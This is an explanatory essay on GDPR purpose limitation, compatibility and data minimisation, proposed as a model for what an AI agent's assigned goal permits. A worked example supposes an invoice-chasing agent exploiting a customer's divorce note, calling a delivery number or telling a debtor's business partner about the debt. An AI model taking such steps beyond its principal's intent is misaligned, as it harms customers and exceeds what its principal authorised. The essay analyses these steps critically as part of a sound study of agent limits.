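# Purpose limitation in data protection law as a model for what an AI agent's goal permits

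## What purpose limitation is, and the question AI agents raise

Purpose limitation is a rule of data protection law. It requires an organisation to decide and state why it is collecting personal data, and forbids it from later using the data in ways incompatible with that purpose. *Purpose limitation*, a guide from the ICO, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, describes a doctor who breaches the rule by sharing the patient list with a spouse who runs a travel agency, so that the agency can offer holiday deals to patients who need to recuperate. The patients gave their details to get medical care, and offering them holidays is incompatible with that purpose, even if some of them would have liked an offer.

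Data protection authorities and courts, most of them European, have spent decades working out what a stated purpose covers, when a new use is close enough to it to be allowed, and how much data it justifies. Anyone who gives an AI agent a goal faces a similar problem, because the agent chooses most of the means of achieving it.

### Who is involved

The main statute is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR), adopted in 2016 and applied across the EU since May 2018. Article 4 defines its terms. Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable human being, called the data subject. Processing covers almost anything one can do with data, including storing, consulting, combining, sending and erasing them. Opening a customer's file is processing even if the reader changes nothing in it.

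The controller is the person or body that decides why and how to process the data. A processor handles data only on the controller's behalf. The European Commission illustrates the difference with a brewery that hires a payroll company. The brewery tells the payroll company when to pay wages, who has left and who has had a pay rise. The payroll company supplies the IT system and stores the employees' data. The brewery is the controller and the payroll company is the processor. If the payroll company started using the salary records to sell loans, it would be choosing its own purpose, and the law would treat it as a controller for that use.

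Each EU country has at least one data protection authority, an independent public body that interprets and enforces the law there. It handles complaints from individuals and can open its own investigations. The European Commission's *Enforcement* lists the sanctions it can impose: a reprimand, a temporary or permanent ban on the processing, and fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a business's worldwide annual turnover. The heads of the national authorities sit on the European Data Protection Board, which issues guidelines and settles disputes between authorities in cross-border cases.

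The Court of Justice of the European Union stands above the national courts on questions of EU law. The European Union describes the Court's job as making sure that every member country applies EU law in the same way. A national judge who is unsure what a provision of EU law means can pause the case and ask the Court, whose answer is called a preliminary ruling. According to the European Parliament's *Competences of the Court of Justice of the European Union*, a court of last instance has to refer such a question. The national court then applies the answer to the dispute, so a ruling from the Court of Justice often explains how to judge a use of data but leaves the verdict to the national court.

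### What the rule says

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR sets out purpose limitation in two parts. A controller may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", and may not later use the data in a way that conflicts with them. The first part, purpose specification, requires the controller to fix and state the purpose no later than when it collects the data. The second part restricts further processing, which is anything the controller does with the data after collecting it. Article 5(1)(c) adds data minimisation, which requires the data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose.

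Applying the two provisions means determining what the purpose is, whether a new use is compatible with it, and how much data the purpose justifies.

The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party's *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013) is probably the most detailed official treatment of the first two. The Working Party was the EU's advisory body on data protection until the Board replaced it in 2018, and it was interpreting the GDPR's predecessor, whose wording on this point is nearly the same. On its reading, a purpose is specified if it is defined well enough to mark the limits of the processing, and explicit if the controller has expressed it clearly and is not hiding another purpose behind it. To be legitimate, a purpose must also comply with laws other than data protection law, such as the law against discrimination. The Working Party added that if a controller announces one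 purpose and pursues another, authorities should use the actual purpose to judge whether the data were necessary.

A controller may put data to a different use as long as the new purpose is not incompatible with the old one, and Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists factors for judging that. Under Article 5(1)(b), archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, and statistics do not count as incompatible, subject to safeguards. Any other new use needs a judgement on the facts. The Working Party explained this flexibility by two competing interests. People who hand over data usually have expectations about how it will be used, and the rule protects those expectations against "mission creep", the gradual spread of data into uses nobody mentioned at the start. But data already gathered can be useful for something else, and a total ban on new uses would waste that value.

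Data minimisation applies even to a controller who never changes the purpose. A clinic that treats a broken wrist is acting within the purpose of medical care, but it would still break Article 5(1)(c) if it collected the patient's bank statements. The usual test in such cases is necessity, which means checking whether the controller could reasonably achieve the purpose as effectively by less intrusive means.

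The Working Party called specifying the purpose a prerequisite for the other requirements, since nobody can judge whether data are relevant or excessive without knowing what they are for. A controller with several purposes must meet the requirements for each one separately. Article 5(2) also requires controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance.

### Where the rule came from

The rule grew out of unease about computerised records. In 1968 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, asked whether existing law protected privacy against modern technology. According to the explanatory report to the Council of Europe's later convention, a study concluded that it did not, and two resolutions followed. In *Resolution (73) 22* (1973), on private-sector data banks, the Council of Europe told governments that nobody should use stored information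 for other purposes "without appropriate authorisation", but it did not specify who could give that authorisation.

The Council of Europe's *Resolution (74) 29* (1974) followed a year later and covered data banks in the public sector. It was strictest about records that touched on intimate private life or might lead to unfair discrimination. For these, a law or public document had to "clearly state the purpose" of storage and use. A change of purpose was allowed if the law explicitly permitted it, a competent authority granted an exception, or the data bank's rules were amended. Both resolutions were recommendations, and both called for permission for any new purpose, however similar it was to the old one.

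The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) introduced the idea of compatibility in its 1980 guidelines. The current version, *Guidelines governing the Protection of Privacy and Transborder Flows of Personal Data* (2013), keeps the basic principles. Controllers must specify their purposes "not later than at the time of data collection". They may use the data for those purposes or for others "not incompatible" with them, but they must specify each new purpose. Any other use requires the data subject's consent or the authority of law.

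The guidelines were not binding, but the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981), known as Convention 108, bound the states that ratified it. Article 5 allowed personal data to be stored only for specified and legitimate purposes, and barred any use "incompatible with those purposes". It also required that the data be "not excessive" for the purpose, an early form of data minimisation.

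Germany arrived at a similar principle through its constitution. The law for a 1983 national census allowed officials to compare census answers with the local civil registers and use them to correct the registers. It also let the statistical offices pass individual records, without names, to other authorities for their own work. The Federal Constitutional Court struck those provisions down in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983*. It upheld the census itself, subject to extra safeguards, and the provision for sharing data with scientists. The Court derived from the constitution a right to "informational self-determination", meaning that individuals may in principle decide for themselves on the disclosure and use of their data. But it accepted that a strict and specific purpose limitation is not feasible when the state collects data for statistics, because the uses of statistics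 are too varied to list beforehand, and that other limits must then make up for its absence.

By the 1990s European countries had data protection laws that differed enough to hinder trade between them. The European Union's *Directive 95/46/EC* (1995) aimed to harmonize them. According to its preamble, its principles give substance to Convention 108 and amplify it. The directive applied the same rule to public bodies and private firms, and added the requirement that purposes be explicit. The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party reported in 2013 that countries still judged compatibility differently. Belgium, in certain cases, considered what data subjects could reasonably expect, Germany and the Netherlands weighed interests against each other, and the United Kingdom and Greece treated the question as part of general ideas of fairness, lawfulness and transparency.

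The GDPR replaced the directive. An early draft would have let a controller use data for an incompatible purpose if it found a new legal ground. The Working Party objected that this would weaken the whole principle and asked for a list of factors instead, which led to the list in Article 6(4). The final text also tightened data minimisation, from data that are "not excessive" to data "limited to what is necessary". The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since amended it. The ICO's guide, updated in March 2026, explains that the UK version now names several purposes that automatically count as compatible, including responding to emergencies and detecting crime.

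### What an AI agent is, and what a goal leaves open

An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions with software tools to reach a goal. It is built on a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots. The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority, describes how an agent breaks a complex task into subtasks and carries them out using tools such as databases, websites and email, and how the result from one tool can affect what the agent does next. Each action, such as reading a file or sending a message, is a step. The person or organisation on whose instructions the agent acts is the principal.

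The AEPD gives the example of an agent that notices a business trip in an employee's calendar, contacts several hotels, checks exchange rates, transport routes, the weather and the news, buys the tickets and sends the employee the plan. Nobody has specifically told it to do any of these things. According to the AEPD, the agent's behaviour depends on its developers, the people who configured it, and the user, who sets the objective and decides which tools it can access.

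Those choices still leave much unsettled. The instruction "Arrange the trip" does not specify whether the agent may send a passport number to four hotels to compare their prices, or buy a nonrefundable ticket. The agent's access rights do not settle this either, because an employer who connects the agent to a mailbox so that it can find booking confirmations also gives it access to everything else in the mailbox. Usefulness to the goal is a poor test of what is permitted, since almost any step that makes success more likely will pass it. A principal could in theory list every permitted step, but that would leave little to delegate. The principal could not write such a list at all for an open-ended task, because nobody can describe the necessary steps or even the finished result when assigning it.

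### The overdue invoices

Suppose a small firm has an agent with access to its accounts, its email and its customer records. The owner types: "get our overdue invoices paid". Some of the customers are companies, and others are private individuals or sole traders. The agent might take any of these steps:

- read the accounts to find out which invoices are past due;
- email a reminder to the address on the invoice;
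- search old correspondence for a promise to pay, or for a complaint that explains why the customer has not;
- offer a discount for payment this week;
- read a salesperson's note about a customer's divorce, and choose the timing of the reminder accordingly;
- call a mobile number that the customer gave for deliveries;
- threaten to sue;
- hand the customer's file to a debt collection agency;
- tell a debtor's business partner about the debt.

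Each step could bring in money, and the owner's five words don't rule any of them out. Most owners would expect the reminder and be appalled by the message to the business partner. They would probably disagree about the steps in between, and some would want to know more about the customer first.

Data protection law already governs part of this. The firm is the controller of its customer records, a sole trader who owes it money is a data subject, and the firm processes data through the agent. The salesperson's note, the delivery number and the message to the business partner all raise ordinary questions of purpose limitation when the debtor is a human being. The discount mainly puts the firm's own money at stake. A threat to sue a limited company may involve hardly any personal data, but the firm's owner might object to it just as strongly. The legal tests could cover steps like these only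 by analogy, with the task purpose replacing the purpose of collection. The task purpose is the end for which the principal gives the agent the task, as stated and as reasonably understood.

The proposal is to treat the purpose of an agent's task as data protection law treats the purpose for which a controller collects personal data. The agent would be permitted to take a step only if the step fell within that purpose or was compatible with it, and only if it used no more data and intruded on people no more than the purpose required.

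## How specific a stated purpose must be

Businesses often describe what they do with personal data in phrases like "marketing purposes", which are as brief as the firm owner's instruction to "get our overdue invoices paid". The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party addressed such phrases in its 2013 opinion, which explains what makes a purpose specified, explicit and legitimate and gives fifteen worked examples in an annex.

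### The three requirements

A purpose is specified if it is detailed enough to show what kind of processing it includes and excludes. The Working Party added that the detail must let others assess whether the controller is complying with the law, and let the controller choose suitable safeguards. The controller must also document that it has worked this out.

By that standard, "marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes", "future research" and "improving users' experience" usually fail unless the controller adds detail. "IT-security purposes" could mean scanning incoming email for viruses or logging every website an employee visits, and an employee who knows only the phrase can't tell which to expect.

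A purpose is explicit if the controller has expressed it so that everyone concerned, including the controller's staff, its processors, the authorities and the data subjects, understands it in the same way. The directive's English and French versions used "explicit", but the German version used *eindeutig*, "unambiguous", which doesn't necessarily require the controller to express the purpose at all. The Working Party looked for common ground and concluded that the controller must communicate enough for everyone to share one understanding. The controller can do this through a notice to data subjects, a filing with the authority or an internal document for its data protection officer, although it has separate duties to inform people.

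A legitimate purpose must comply with the law, including employment law, consumer law and court precedents. Customs, codes of ethics and contracts can also matter, and a legitimate purpose may stop being legitimate as society changes. In one of the Working Party's examples, a business charges white customers more than Asian customers. It hides this by sending coupons with bigger discounts to people with Asian surnames, and tells customers only that it may use loyalty card data for marketing. Describing the purpose precisely would not have made it lawful, because it is discriminatory. But the Working Party observed that if the business had announced the price difference on its front door, everyone would have seen the discrimination.

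The German lawyer Thomas Helbing, in Data Protection Hub's *Purpose Limitation (Article 5(1)(b) GDPR)*, calls the legitimacy requirement a coarse filter that catches only blatant infringements. A controller with an ordinary commercial aim will rarely fail it and is more likely to err by describing that aim too loosely.

### How much detail is enough

How much detail a stated purpose needs depends on the context. The Working Party imagined a boutique whose only direct marketing is a catalogue it posts once a year to its 200 customers. It is specific enough for the boutique to tell customers, when they sign up, that it will use their data only to send the catalogue, that it won't share the data, and that they can unsubscribe at any time. A large online retailer that analyses its customers' behaviour to target advertising at them must also explain how it processes their data and disclose the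 criteria it uses to profile them. Although both businesses are doing marketing, the boutique can say less because its customers can easily picture what will happen to their addresses.

Sometimes the controller hardly needs to explain the purpose. A local trader who installs a heating system and services it every year needs the customer's name, address and telephone number, and the customer already knows why. A trader who also wants to send advertisements for other services must say so. Similarly, job applicants know that an employer will read their CVs to fill the current vacancy, but an employer who intends to consult the CVs again for later vacancies or promotions has to tell the applicants.

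According to Data Protection Hub, the general rule is that a purpose must be more precise the more sensitive the data, the more extensive the processing and the more serious the consequences for the data subject. A controller therefore sometimes has to describe how it will process data as well as why. The retailer's customers, for example, could guess that it wants to sell more goods, but not how it profiles them.

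An owner who tells a bookkeeper who has worked there for ten years to "get our overdue invoices paid" has probably said enough, because the bookkeeper knows how the firm treats late payers. An agent that started work this morning has no such history. The reminder email is customary enough that the owner doesn't need to mention it, but using a note about a customer's divorce is about as far from customary as the retailer's profiling.

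### Overall purposes

A controller doesn't have to list every operation as a separate purpose. Processing a claim for a social benefit involves verifying the claimant's identity, checking eligibility and consulting other agencies' records, and the Working Party accepted that one overall purpose can cover them all. But it warned controllers against naming a single broad purpose to justify uses only remotely related to the original one. The controller should still break the overall purpose down far enough to judge whether each part is lawful and what safeguards it needs.

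Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, the PCPD, applied a similar distinction to the Octopus Card, a payment card. One purpose listed in the card's terms was to serve as a source of information "for other related purposes". The commissioner found this too loose because it could include remotely related purposes as well as directly related ones. Hong Kong's law does allow general wording if people can work out with reasonable certainty what will happen to their data.

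Population registers show how a very broad purpose can still work. Governments use them for taxation, elections, schools, health care and military service, and the laws governing them often permit use for "any public task". According to the Working Party, those laws also contain detailed provisions on who may see the data, in what situations and for what purposes, and these provisions give people legal certainty.

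For the firm with the unpaid invoices, getting paid could be an overall purpose that covers finding overdue invoices, looking up customers' addresses and sending reminders. Deciding which of those customers should get credit next year would use the same records, but it is a separate purpose that the owner would have to state.

### Legal detail, and purposes that don't match the facts

The Working Party cautioned that a long description of a purpose can be counterproductive if it is overly legalistic and offers disclaimers instead of useful information. It recommended layered notices, which give the key facts first and the rest to anyone who wants it. In its example, a website for teenagers who plan running routes keeps each route private by default. Before saving a route, the user chooses whether to keep it private, share it with friends or publish it. A warning icon next to the publish option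 leads to an explanation of the risks, and a fuller notice is available elsewhere on the site.

A controller that states no purpose, inconsistent purposes, or an untrue one is still not free to use the data as it likes, or to pick whichever reading of its own documents suits it. The Working Party treated the published purpose as the main indicator of what the controller is doing, but not as conclusive. If the published purpose doesn't match reality, an authority has to reconstruct the actual purpose from all the facts and from what data subjects commonly understand and reasonably expect based on those facts. In the loyalty card example, an authority would learn more about the actual purpose from the coupons than from the notice.

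### The Latvian tax case

In Case C-175/20, decided in February 2022, the Court of Justice considered how far a public body must explain and limit a demand for data. The Latvian tax authority was in dispute with SS, a company that runs a website where people advertise used cars. The authority once had access to data from the advertisements, but SS withdrew that access.

On 28 August 2018 the authority demanded that the company restore its access to the vehicle identification numbers on the site, according to the Danish law firm Horten's *EU judgment Tax authorities must comply with GDPR in connection with controls*. It also demanded information on every passenger car advertised between 14 July and 31 August. For each advertisement it wanted the link, the text, the make and model, the identification number, the price and the seller's telephone number, in a format it could filter. The deadline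 was 3 September. If the company couldn't restore access, it had to explain why and send in the previous month's advertisements by the third day of every month. The authority set no end date for these deliveries.

The authority relied on a tax law that obliges online advertising services to hand over, on request, the information they have about taxable persons who advertise with them. Mikiver and Siitam (2024), in *Data-driven Public Administration and the GDPR*, point out that the authority wanted the data to find out which of the site's customers might be breaking the law, and wasn't pursuing any specific infringement.

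The company refused, arguing that the demand violated purpose limitation and proportionality. The authority's management and an administrative court both rejected its challenges, but the appeal court referred the case to the Court of Justice.

The Court held that the GDPR applied in full. The regulation exempts bodies that process data to investigate or prosecute crimes, but the tax authority was not acting as one (Barbey, 2022, *L'application du RGPD aux autorités fiscales*). A country may also pass a law restricting some of the GDPR's duties for important public interests such as taxation. Any such law must be clear, precise and foreseeable, and Latvia had not passed one.

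The Court then set out its requirements for a purpose, which it summarised eight months later in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022). The controller must identify its purposes by the time it collects the data and state them clearly, and the purposes must ensure that the processing has a lawful basis. In Barbey's account, the appeal court had asked about a demand that gave no purpose and covered an indefinite period. The Court accepted that collecting taxes and combating fraud are tasks in the public interest, and that national law could require the company to supply data for them.

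The judgment is less clear about how precise that provision has to be. Mikiver and Siitam infer that a general law may be enough if the authority gives adequate reasons for each request, so that the law and the request together supply the necessary detail. They regret that the Court never said whether the Latvian law met the standard. On Data Protection Hub's reading of the GDPR, a purpose written into a statute is usually broader than the purpose of any particular use of data, and the controller must still determine each time which of the possible purposes it is pursuing.

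The Court was firmer about the extent of the demand. The authority could not collect personal data generally and indiscriminately, and had to leave out anything not strictly necessary for its purpose. National law had to use objective criteria to define when an online service must hand over its users' data. The collection period could not be longer than strictly necessary, and the authority had to prove that the duration was necessary, but the lack of an end date did not automatically make the demand excessive. The Court left the Latvian court to decide whether the demand met these conditions.

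A genuine and lawful purpose may therefore do little to limit what a controller collects. If the aim is to discover unknown tax evaders among people who sell cars, any advertisement might be relevant, so the Court had to limit the amount of data separately. An agent that searches a firm's whole mailbox for reasons why customers haven't paid is in a similar position, because any email might contain a reason and the only way to find out which ones do is to read them all.

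### Three versions of the invoice instruction

The owner of the firm could replace the original five words with something vaguer:

"Improve our cash flow."

A cautious owner might borrow the style of a contract:

"Pursue all overdue sums through appropriate channels, using accounting, contact and other customer records where relevant. Offer incentives and start recovery measures, including through third parties, where commercially reasonable. Carry out related credit-management activities."

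Or the owner could write:

"Check the accounts for overdue invoices, and read our emails about each one. Then email a reminder to the address on the invoice. If the customer disputes the invoice, or hasn't paid a week after a second reminder, leave it to me. Don't offer discounts, threaten anyone or contact anyone else about the debt."

The table applies each version to the nine steps that the agent might take.

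| Step | "Improve our cash flow" | Contract style | Plain instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the accounts | Probably allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Email a reminder | Unclear | Allowed if "appropriate" | Allowed |
| Search old correspondence | Unclear | Allowed if "relevant" | Allowed for emails about that invoice |
| Offer a discount | Unclear | Allowed if "commercially reasonable" | Ruled out |
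| Use the note about the divorce | Unclear | Allowed if "relevant" | Ruled out |
| Call the delivery number | Unclear | Allowed if "appropriate" | Ruled out |
| Threaten to sue | Unclear | Allowed if "commercially reasonable" | Ruled out |
| Hand the file to a collection agency | Unclear | Allowed if "commercially reasonable" | Ruled out |
| Tell the debtor's business partner | Unclear | Unclear | Ruled out |

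An agent told to "improve our cash flow" could work on invoices, but it could just as well delay paying the firm's suppliers. The contract-style version mentions almost every kind of step but settles little more, because words like "appropriate" leave the decision to the agent. The Working Party thought this kind of detail could do more harm than good.

The plain version settles all nine steps, though it leaves open how to word the email and what to do if a customer asks to pay in instalments. The wording hardly needs a rule. A request for instalments is different because it affects the firm's money, so the agent would have to ask or judge whether agreeing is close enough to what the owner wanted. The precision also has a drawback, because if the owner would happily have given 5% off for immediate payment, the firm may now wait longer for its money. The owner could write these instructions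 only because chasing invoices is routine, and some goals are much harder to specify in advance.

### Whether broad drafting defeats the rule

A controller that wants more freedom might list every use it could ever want in its initial notice. No later use would then look new, and the rule would make notices longer without limiting how the controller uses data.

The Working Party considered a similar case, a retail bank whose general terms say that it will use clients' data to provide the services they request, tell them about other services, prevent fraud and meet its reporting duties. Providing the requested services is a clear enough purpose for most clients. The other purposes may be compatible with it or required by law, but the Working Party found them too general to be a useful specification. It also doubted that listing them gave the bank any further permission to use the data, because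 the additional uses weren't necessary to perform the contract and the clients hadn't unambiguously consented to them.

An authority doesn't have to accept the controller's wording of its purpose and can work out the purpose from the facts. Even a notice carefully drafted by lawyers can't legitimise a use if the notice is misleading or its terms are unfair. The Working Party also rejected a purely formal test of whether the written purpose covers each new use. Such a test would encourage controllers to write ever more legalistic purposes to leave themselves room for new uses. The Working Party preferred to ask how people understand the purpose, or should understand it, in its context. A controller that fails to specify its purpose properly risks a ban on the processing or other sanctions.

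This answer works well against a private company with an evasive notice, but only if someone investigates. Until then the company can keep using the data, and the people affected may never find out. The answer is weaker against a legislature. The Latvian law was very broad, but the Court did not strike it down or ask what car sellers had expected. It left the law's breadth largely alone and relied on necessity to limit what the authority could collect.

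The person who drafts an agent's purpose has different motives. A bank that drafts broadly gains freedom at its clients' expense, whereas an owner who tells an agent to "do whatever it takes" mostly gives up protection against the agent's mistakes, probably without meaning to. Reconstructing the purpose would still help. The agent could consider how the firm has treated late payers before and what a person in the owner's position would ordinarily mean, but it would have to do this before acting, whereas an authority usually does it afterwards, with the evidence available. The owner also can't waive other people's rights. If a debtor is a private individual, the firm is still the controller of that person's data, and "whatever it takes" gives it no additional right to use the note about the divorce.

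## How authorities judge whether a new purpose is compatible

Suppose a customer gave the firm with the overdue invoices a mobile number so that a driver could call on the day of a delivery. The firm now wants to call that number about the debt. Arranging deliveries and collecting debts are both specific and lawful purposes, so whether the firm may make the call depends on the compatibility test in Article 6(4) of the GDPR.

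The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party devoted much of its 2013 opinion to this test and illustrated it with more than twenty examples. The examples predate the GDPR and are not decided cases, but they show how an authority would reason from the factors in Article 6(4).

### Why the law forbids incompatibility

Lawmakers required only that a later use of data not be incompatible with the original purpose, rather than that it serve that purpose. The Working Party took this double negative as a sign that lawmakers wanted to leave controllers some flexibility. Sometimes neither the controller nor the data subject thinks at first of a use that later turns out to be valuable, and sometimes people's expectations change.

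If the law required a new purpose to be identical to the original one, an authority could compare the new use with the controller's original wording. The Working Party conceded that this formal assessment might look more objective, but it preferred a substantive assessment, which depends on how people understand both purposes.

The choice of assessment can change the result. A shop that reserves the right to use loyalty card data for "marketing purposes" might pass a formal assessment even if it uses the data to work out which customers are pregnant. A vehicle registry that helps a manufacturer warn drivers about a dangerous fault might fail one because no document mentions recalls. The Working Party considered both cases and found the shop's use incompatible and the registry's compatible.

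### The five factors

Article 6(4) tells the controller to consider, among other things:

- any link between the original purpose and the new one;
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the data subjects;
- the nature of the data, especially whether they belong to a specially protected category, such as health data, or concern criminal convictions;
- the possible consequences of the new use for the data subjects;
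- the existence of appropriate safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.

The Working Party had treated the nature of the data and the consequences as a single factor, so its opinion lists four.

The link between the original purpose and the new one depends on their substance more than their wording. A new use may be a logical next step from the original purpose, be only partly connected to it, or be unrelated. The further apart the purposes are, the harder the new use is to justify. In one example, a government department keeps certificates showing that its staff passed a security check, so that auditors can confirm it carried out the checks. Auditing furthers the purpose of the checks, which counts towards compatibility.

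The context matters because it shapes what a reasonable person in the data subject's position would expect. Those expectations depend on what is customary and how much choice the person had. The test is stricter if the law required people to hand over their data, or if they couldn't easily have used another provider. A doctor's patients or a lawyer's clients can expect stricter confidentiality than a shop's customers.

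Sensitive data leave less room for new uses. The Working Party counted location data, biometric data and the content of communications as sensitive, and suggested extra care with data about children and other vulnerable people.

The consequences of a new use can be good or bad, and include the distress of losing control over personal information. The Working Party also considered whether the controller would publish the data, combine them with other records or pass them to someone else. Harmful or uncertain effects count against a new use, as does the availability of a less harmful way to achieve the same objective.

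Safeguards can compensate for weaknesses elsewhere in the assessment. A controller might remove names, give people more information, or let them object. If the purpose has changed, the controller must at least specify the new one, but specifying it often won't be enough.

The Working Party didn't assign weights to the factors. It wrote that the assessment needs common sense and can't become a mechanical check, though researchers have since tried to automate it.

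### The vegetable-box retailer

Many cases don't need a full assessment. The Working Party gave the example of an online retailer that uses a customer's address and bank details every week to deliver a box of organic vegetables and take payment. This further processing is obviously compatible, so nobody needs to analyse it.

Suppose the retailer also wants to use the customer's email address and purchase history to send personalised offers for similar products, including organic dairy. It wants to give the same information, along with the customer's name and telephone number, to a business contact who has opened an organic butchery nearby. The retailer can't assume either use is compatible. It has to weigh the factors, and may find that it can send the offers but not share the data.

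EU rules on electronic marketing make a similar distinction. Businesses normally need consent before they email advertisements, but they may email existing customers about their own similar products if the customers can opt out. The dairy offers might qualify for this exception, but the butcher's advertisements would not.

Finally, the retailer installs software that detects whether a customer uses an Apple computer or a Windows PC and secretly gives Windows users bigger discounts. A reasonable person would find this unexpected and objectionable. The Working Party considered such uses highly likely to be incompatible, and thought further analysis worthwhile only in marginal cases.

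The firm's options for collecting its debts cover the same range. Emailing a reminder to the address on the invoice is about as routine as delivering the vegetables, but timing the reminder to exploit a customer's divorce is objectionable no matter how well it works.

Calling the delivery number is a less clear case. Delivery and payment are parts of the same sale, and a telephone number is not especially sensitive. But the customer may have given the number of a spouse or neighbour who would be at home that day, and that person would find out about the debt from the call. The firm could reduce the risk by trying email first and not mentioning the debt until it knows who has answered.

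### How the factors combine

The Working Party also considered the doctor who shares patients' details with a spouse who runs a travel agency. Selling holidays has no direct link to medical care. Patients expect confidentiality, and the doctor has an ethical duty not to take commercial advantage of them when they are vulnerable. The data concern their health and are going to a third party. The couple could have put brochures in the waiting room instead, if the ethical rules allowed it. Every factor the Working Party discussed points towards incompatibility, so the example offers little guidance for cases where the factors conflict.

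The Working Party considered a school that sends the contact details of its pupils aged 8 to 13, and of their parents, to a non-profit organisation that teaches children to use the internet safely. The organisation then posts leaflets inviting them to a workshop. The workshop's aims are close to the school's, and it could benefit the children. But the school could have told the parents about it without sharing anyone's details. The Working Party thought this unnecessary transfer suggested that the new purpose was incompatible with the original one, despite the good intentions.

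The school's mistake was its choice of means, since the Working Party accepted that using the data to organise the workshop would not necessarily be a problem in itself. An AI agent could make the same mistake while pursuing a proper goal, for instance by sending a customer list to an outside service when it could have contacted the customers directly.

Two loyalty card examples show how similar purposes can lead to different results. In one, a department store analyses purchases to predict whether a customer is pregnant and how many months along she is, then uses the prediction to adapt its offers. Its terms mention only marketing, special offers and discount coupons. A father complains after more and more pregnancy-related advertisements arrive at the family home and he finds out that his teenage daughter is three months pregnant.

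A chain of gardening shops also analyses its customers' purchases. When customers sign up for a card, they can choose personalised discounts based on their purchase history, or keep their details private and receive only general discounts. The chain explains how it calculates the offers, and customers share tips on its forum for getting better offers. One customer who chose personalised discounts gets an offer of 30% off a new lawnmower just as her old one starts having problems.

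Both shops profile customers to sell them things, and neither starts with particularly sensitive data. The Working Party found a strong indication of incompatibility in the pregnancy case, mainly because of how the store processed the data and its lack of safeguards. Many customers would object to a secret prediction of pregnancy, but an offer for a new lawnmower when the old one is due for replacement is predictable and even convenient. The gardening chain had also given customers a real choice. The Working Party added that a company that has to disclose its criteria is much less likely to use unfair ones.

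The shops differ both in what they infer and in how open they are about it, so the comparison doesn't settle whether the department store could predict pregnancies if it explained the practice and customers agreed to it.

In the car recall example, a manufacturer discovers a fault that could cause serious accidents. Product safety law requires the manufacturer to inform customers "by all reasonable means", but doesn't specify how. The national vehicle registry gives it an up-to-date list of owners. The legislation on vehicle registration doesn't specifically provide for sharing the list, but the registry's standard contract forbids the manufacturer to use it for anything else, such as marketing.

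Warning owners is somewhat related to registering their cars, and they might expect it or at least not mind. Car ownership is not overly sensitive information. The owners also benefit directly, because the registry's addresses are probably more reliable than the manufacturer's sales records. Transferring the data to a private company creates some risk, which the contract reduces. The Working Party concluded that the use was probably compatible, but recommended changing the law to clearly permit such transfers.

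The Working Party did not discuss whether the registry could have written to the owners itself, although a similar alternative counted heavily against the school. Perhaps the danger to drivers explains the different treatment. The two examples are hard to reconcile by looking only at the link between the purposes.

The table summarises five more of the Working Party's examples.

| Original use | New use | Assessment | Main considerations |
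|---|---|---|---|
| Breathalyser tests that bus drivers must take before each shift | Checking whether drivers arrive on time | Strong indication of incompatibility | Unrelated purpose, compulsory test, no notice |
| Supermarket loyalty card records | Sending health advice to customers who buy a lot of alcohol or fatty food | Significant doubts | Sensitive inferences, no notice, leaflets in the shop would do |
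| Medical examination for a job in one government department | Rejecting the candidate for a job in another department two years later | Points to incompatibility | Health data, serious consequences, informal arrangement between the departments |
| Claims for housing grants | Finding houses illegally converted into flats without fire precautions | Borderline | Different purposes and possible penalties, but a benefit to safety and few alternatives |
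| Patients' testimonials on an acupuncturist's website | Emailing them advertisements for food supplements | Probably incompatible | Health data, unrelated purpose, publication doesn't permit every use |

### How safeguards can offset a weak link

The Working Party considered a case in which a transport department asks a telecommunications company for its customers' location data to calculate how fast vehicles are moving on different roads. The department uses the results to plan traffic-calming measures, and road deaths fall significantly. The Working Party saw a strong initial indication of incompatibility, because most people wouldn't expect this use of their data and location data are relatively sensitive.

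But the company anonymises the data before handing them over. It also assesses the possible effects, tests whether anyone could identify the customers, and consults the groups concerned. Assuming the remaining risk was very low, the Working Party was much less worried about incompatibility. If people can no longer be identified at all, the data are no longer personal and data protection law stops applying.

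The safeguard has to work, however. In another example, a government department publishes detailed statistics on victims of rape and sexual assault in a conservative neighbourhood, wrongly believing the data is anonymous. Relatives identify some of the women, the community rejects several of them, and one kills herself. People might reasonably have expected the department to produce statistics, but they would also have expected it to rule out any possibility of identification.

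Some safeguards prevent a particular harm without hiding anyone's identity. The two government departments in the table could have agreed to share only the certificates of candidates who passed their medical examinations. That would have saved the cost of repeating examinations, and candidates who had failed would still have had a second chance.

### When consent or a statute replaces the test

Under Article 6(4) of the GDPR, a controller doesn't need to apply the compatibility test if the data subject consents to the new purpose. This gives consent a stronger effect than the Working Party did before the GDPR, when it treated consent as a safeguard that could help compensate for a change of purpose. The consent must be genuine in both cases.

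In one of the Working Party's examples, the manager of a small trekking company takes photographs of eight customers on a holiday and shares them on the understanding that they are for personal use. Two years later he wants to put some of the more intimate pictures on the company's website, so he asks the people in them for consent at a reunion. Some sign a simple form and others refuse, and he uploads only the pictures he has consent for. The Working Party accepted this even though the purpose had changed significantly.

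The Working Party took a different view of a leading photo-sharing site that had promised users that they would share photos only "with whom you want, when you want". After two years, the site announces that it may use all their photos for any purpose, including advertising. Users have 30 days to remove their pictures and must click "I accept" to keep using the site. The trekkers could refuse without losing anything, but the site's users have few suitable alternatives, and the Working Party doubted that their consent would be enough.

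Under Article 6(4), an EU or national law can also replace the compatibility test if it is a necessary and proportionate way to protect certain public interests, such as national security, the prevention of crime or tax collection. The Working Party thought that a law should describe the data, the purposes and means of processing, who may use the data, the procedure, and the safeguards against arbitrary interference, rather than just name an aim and a controller.

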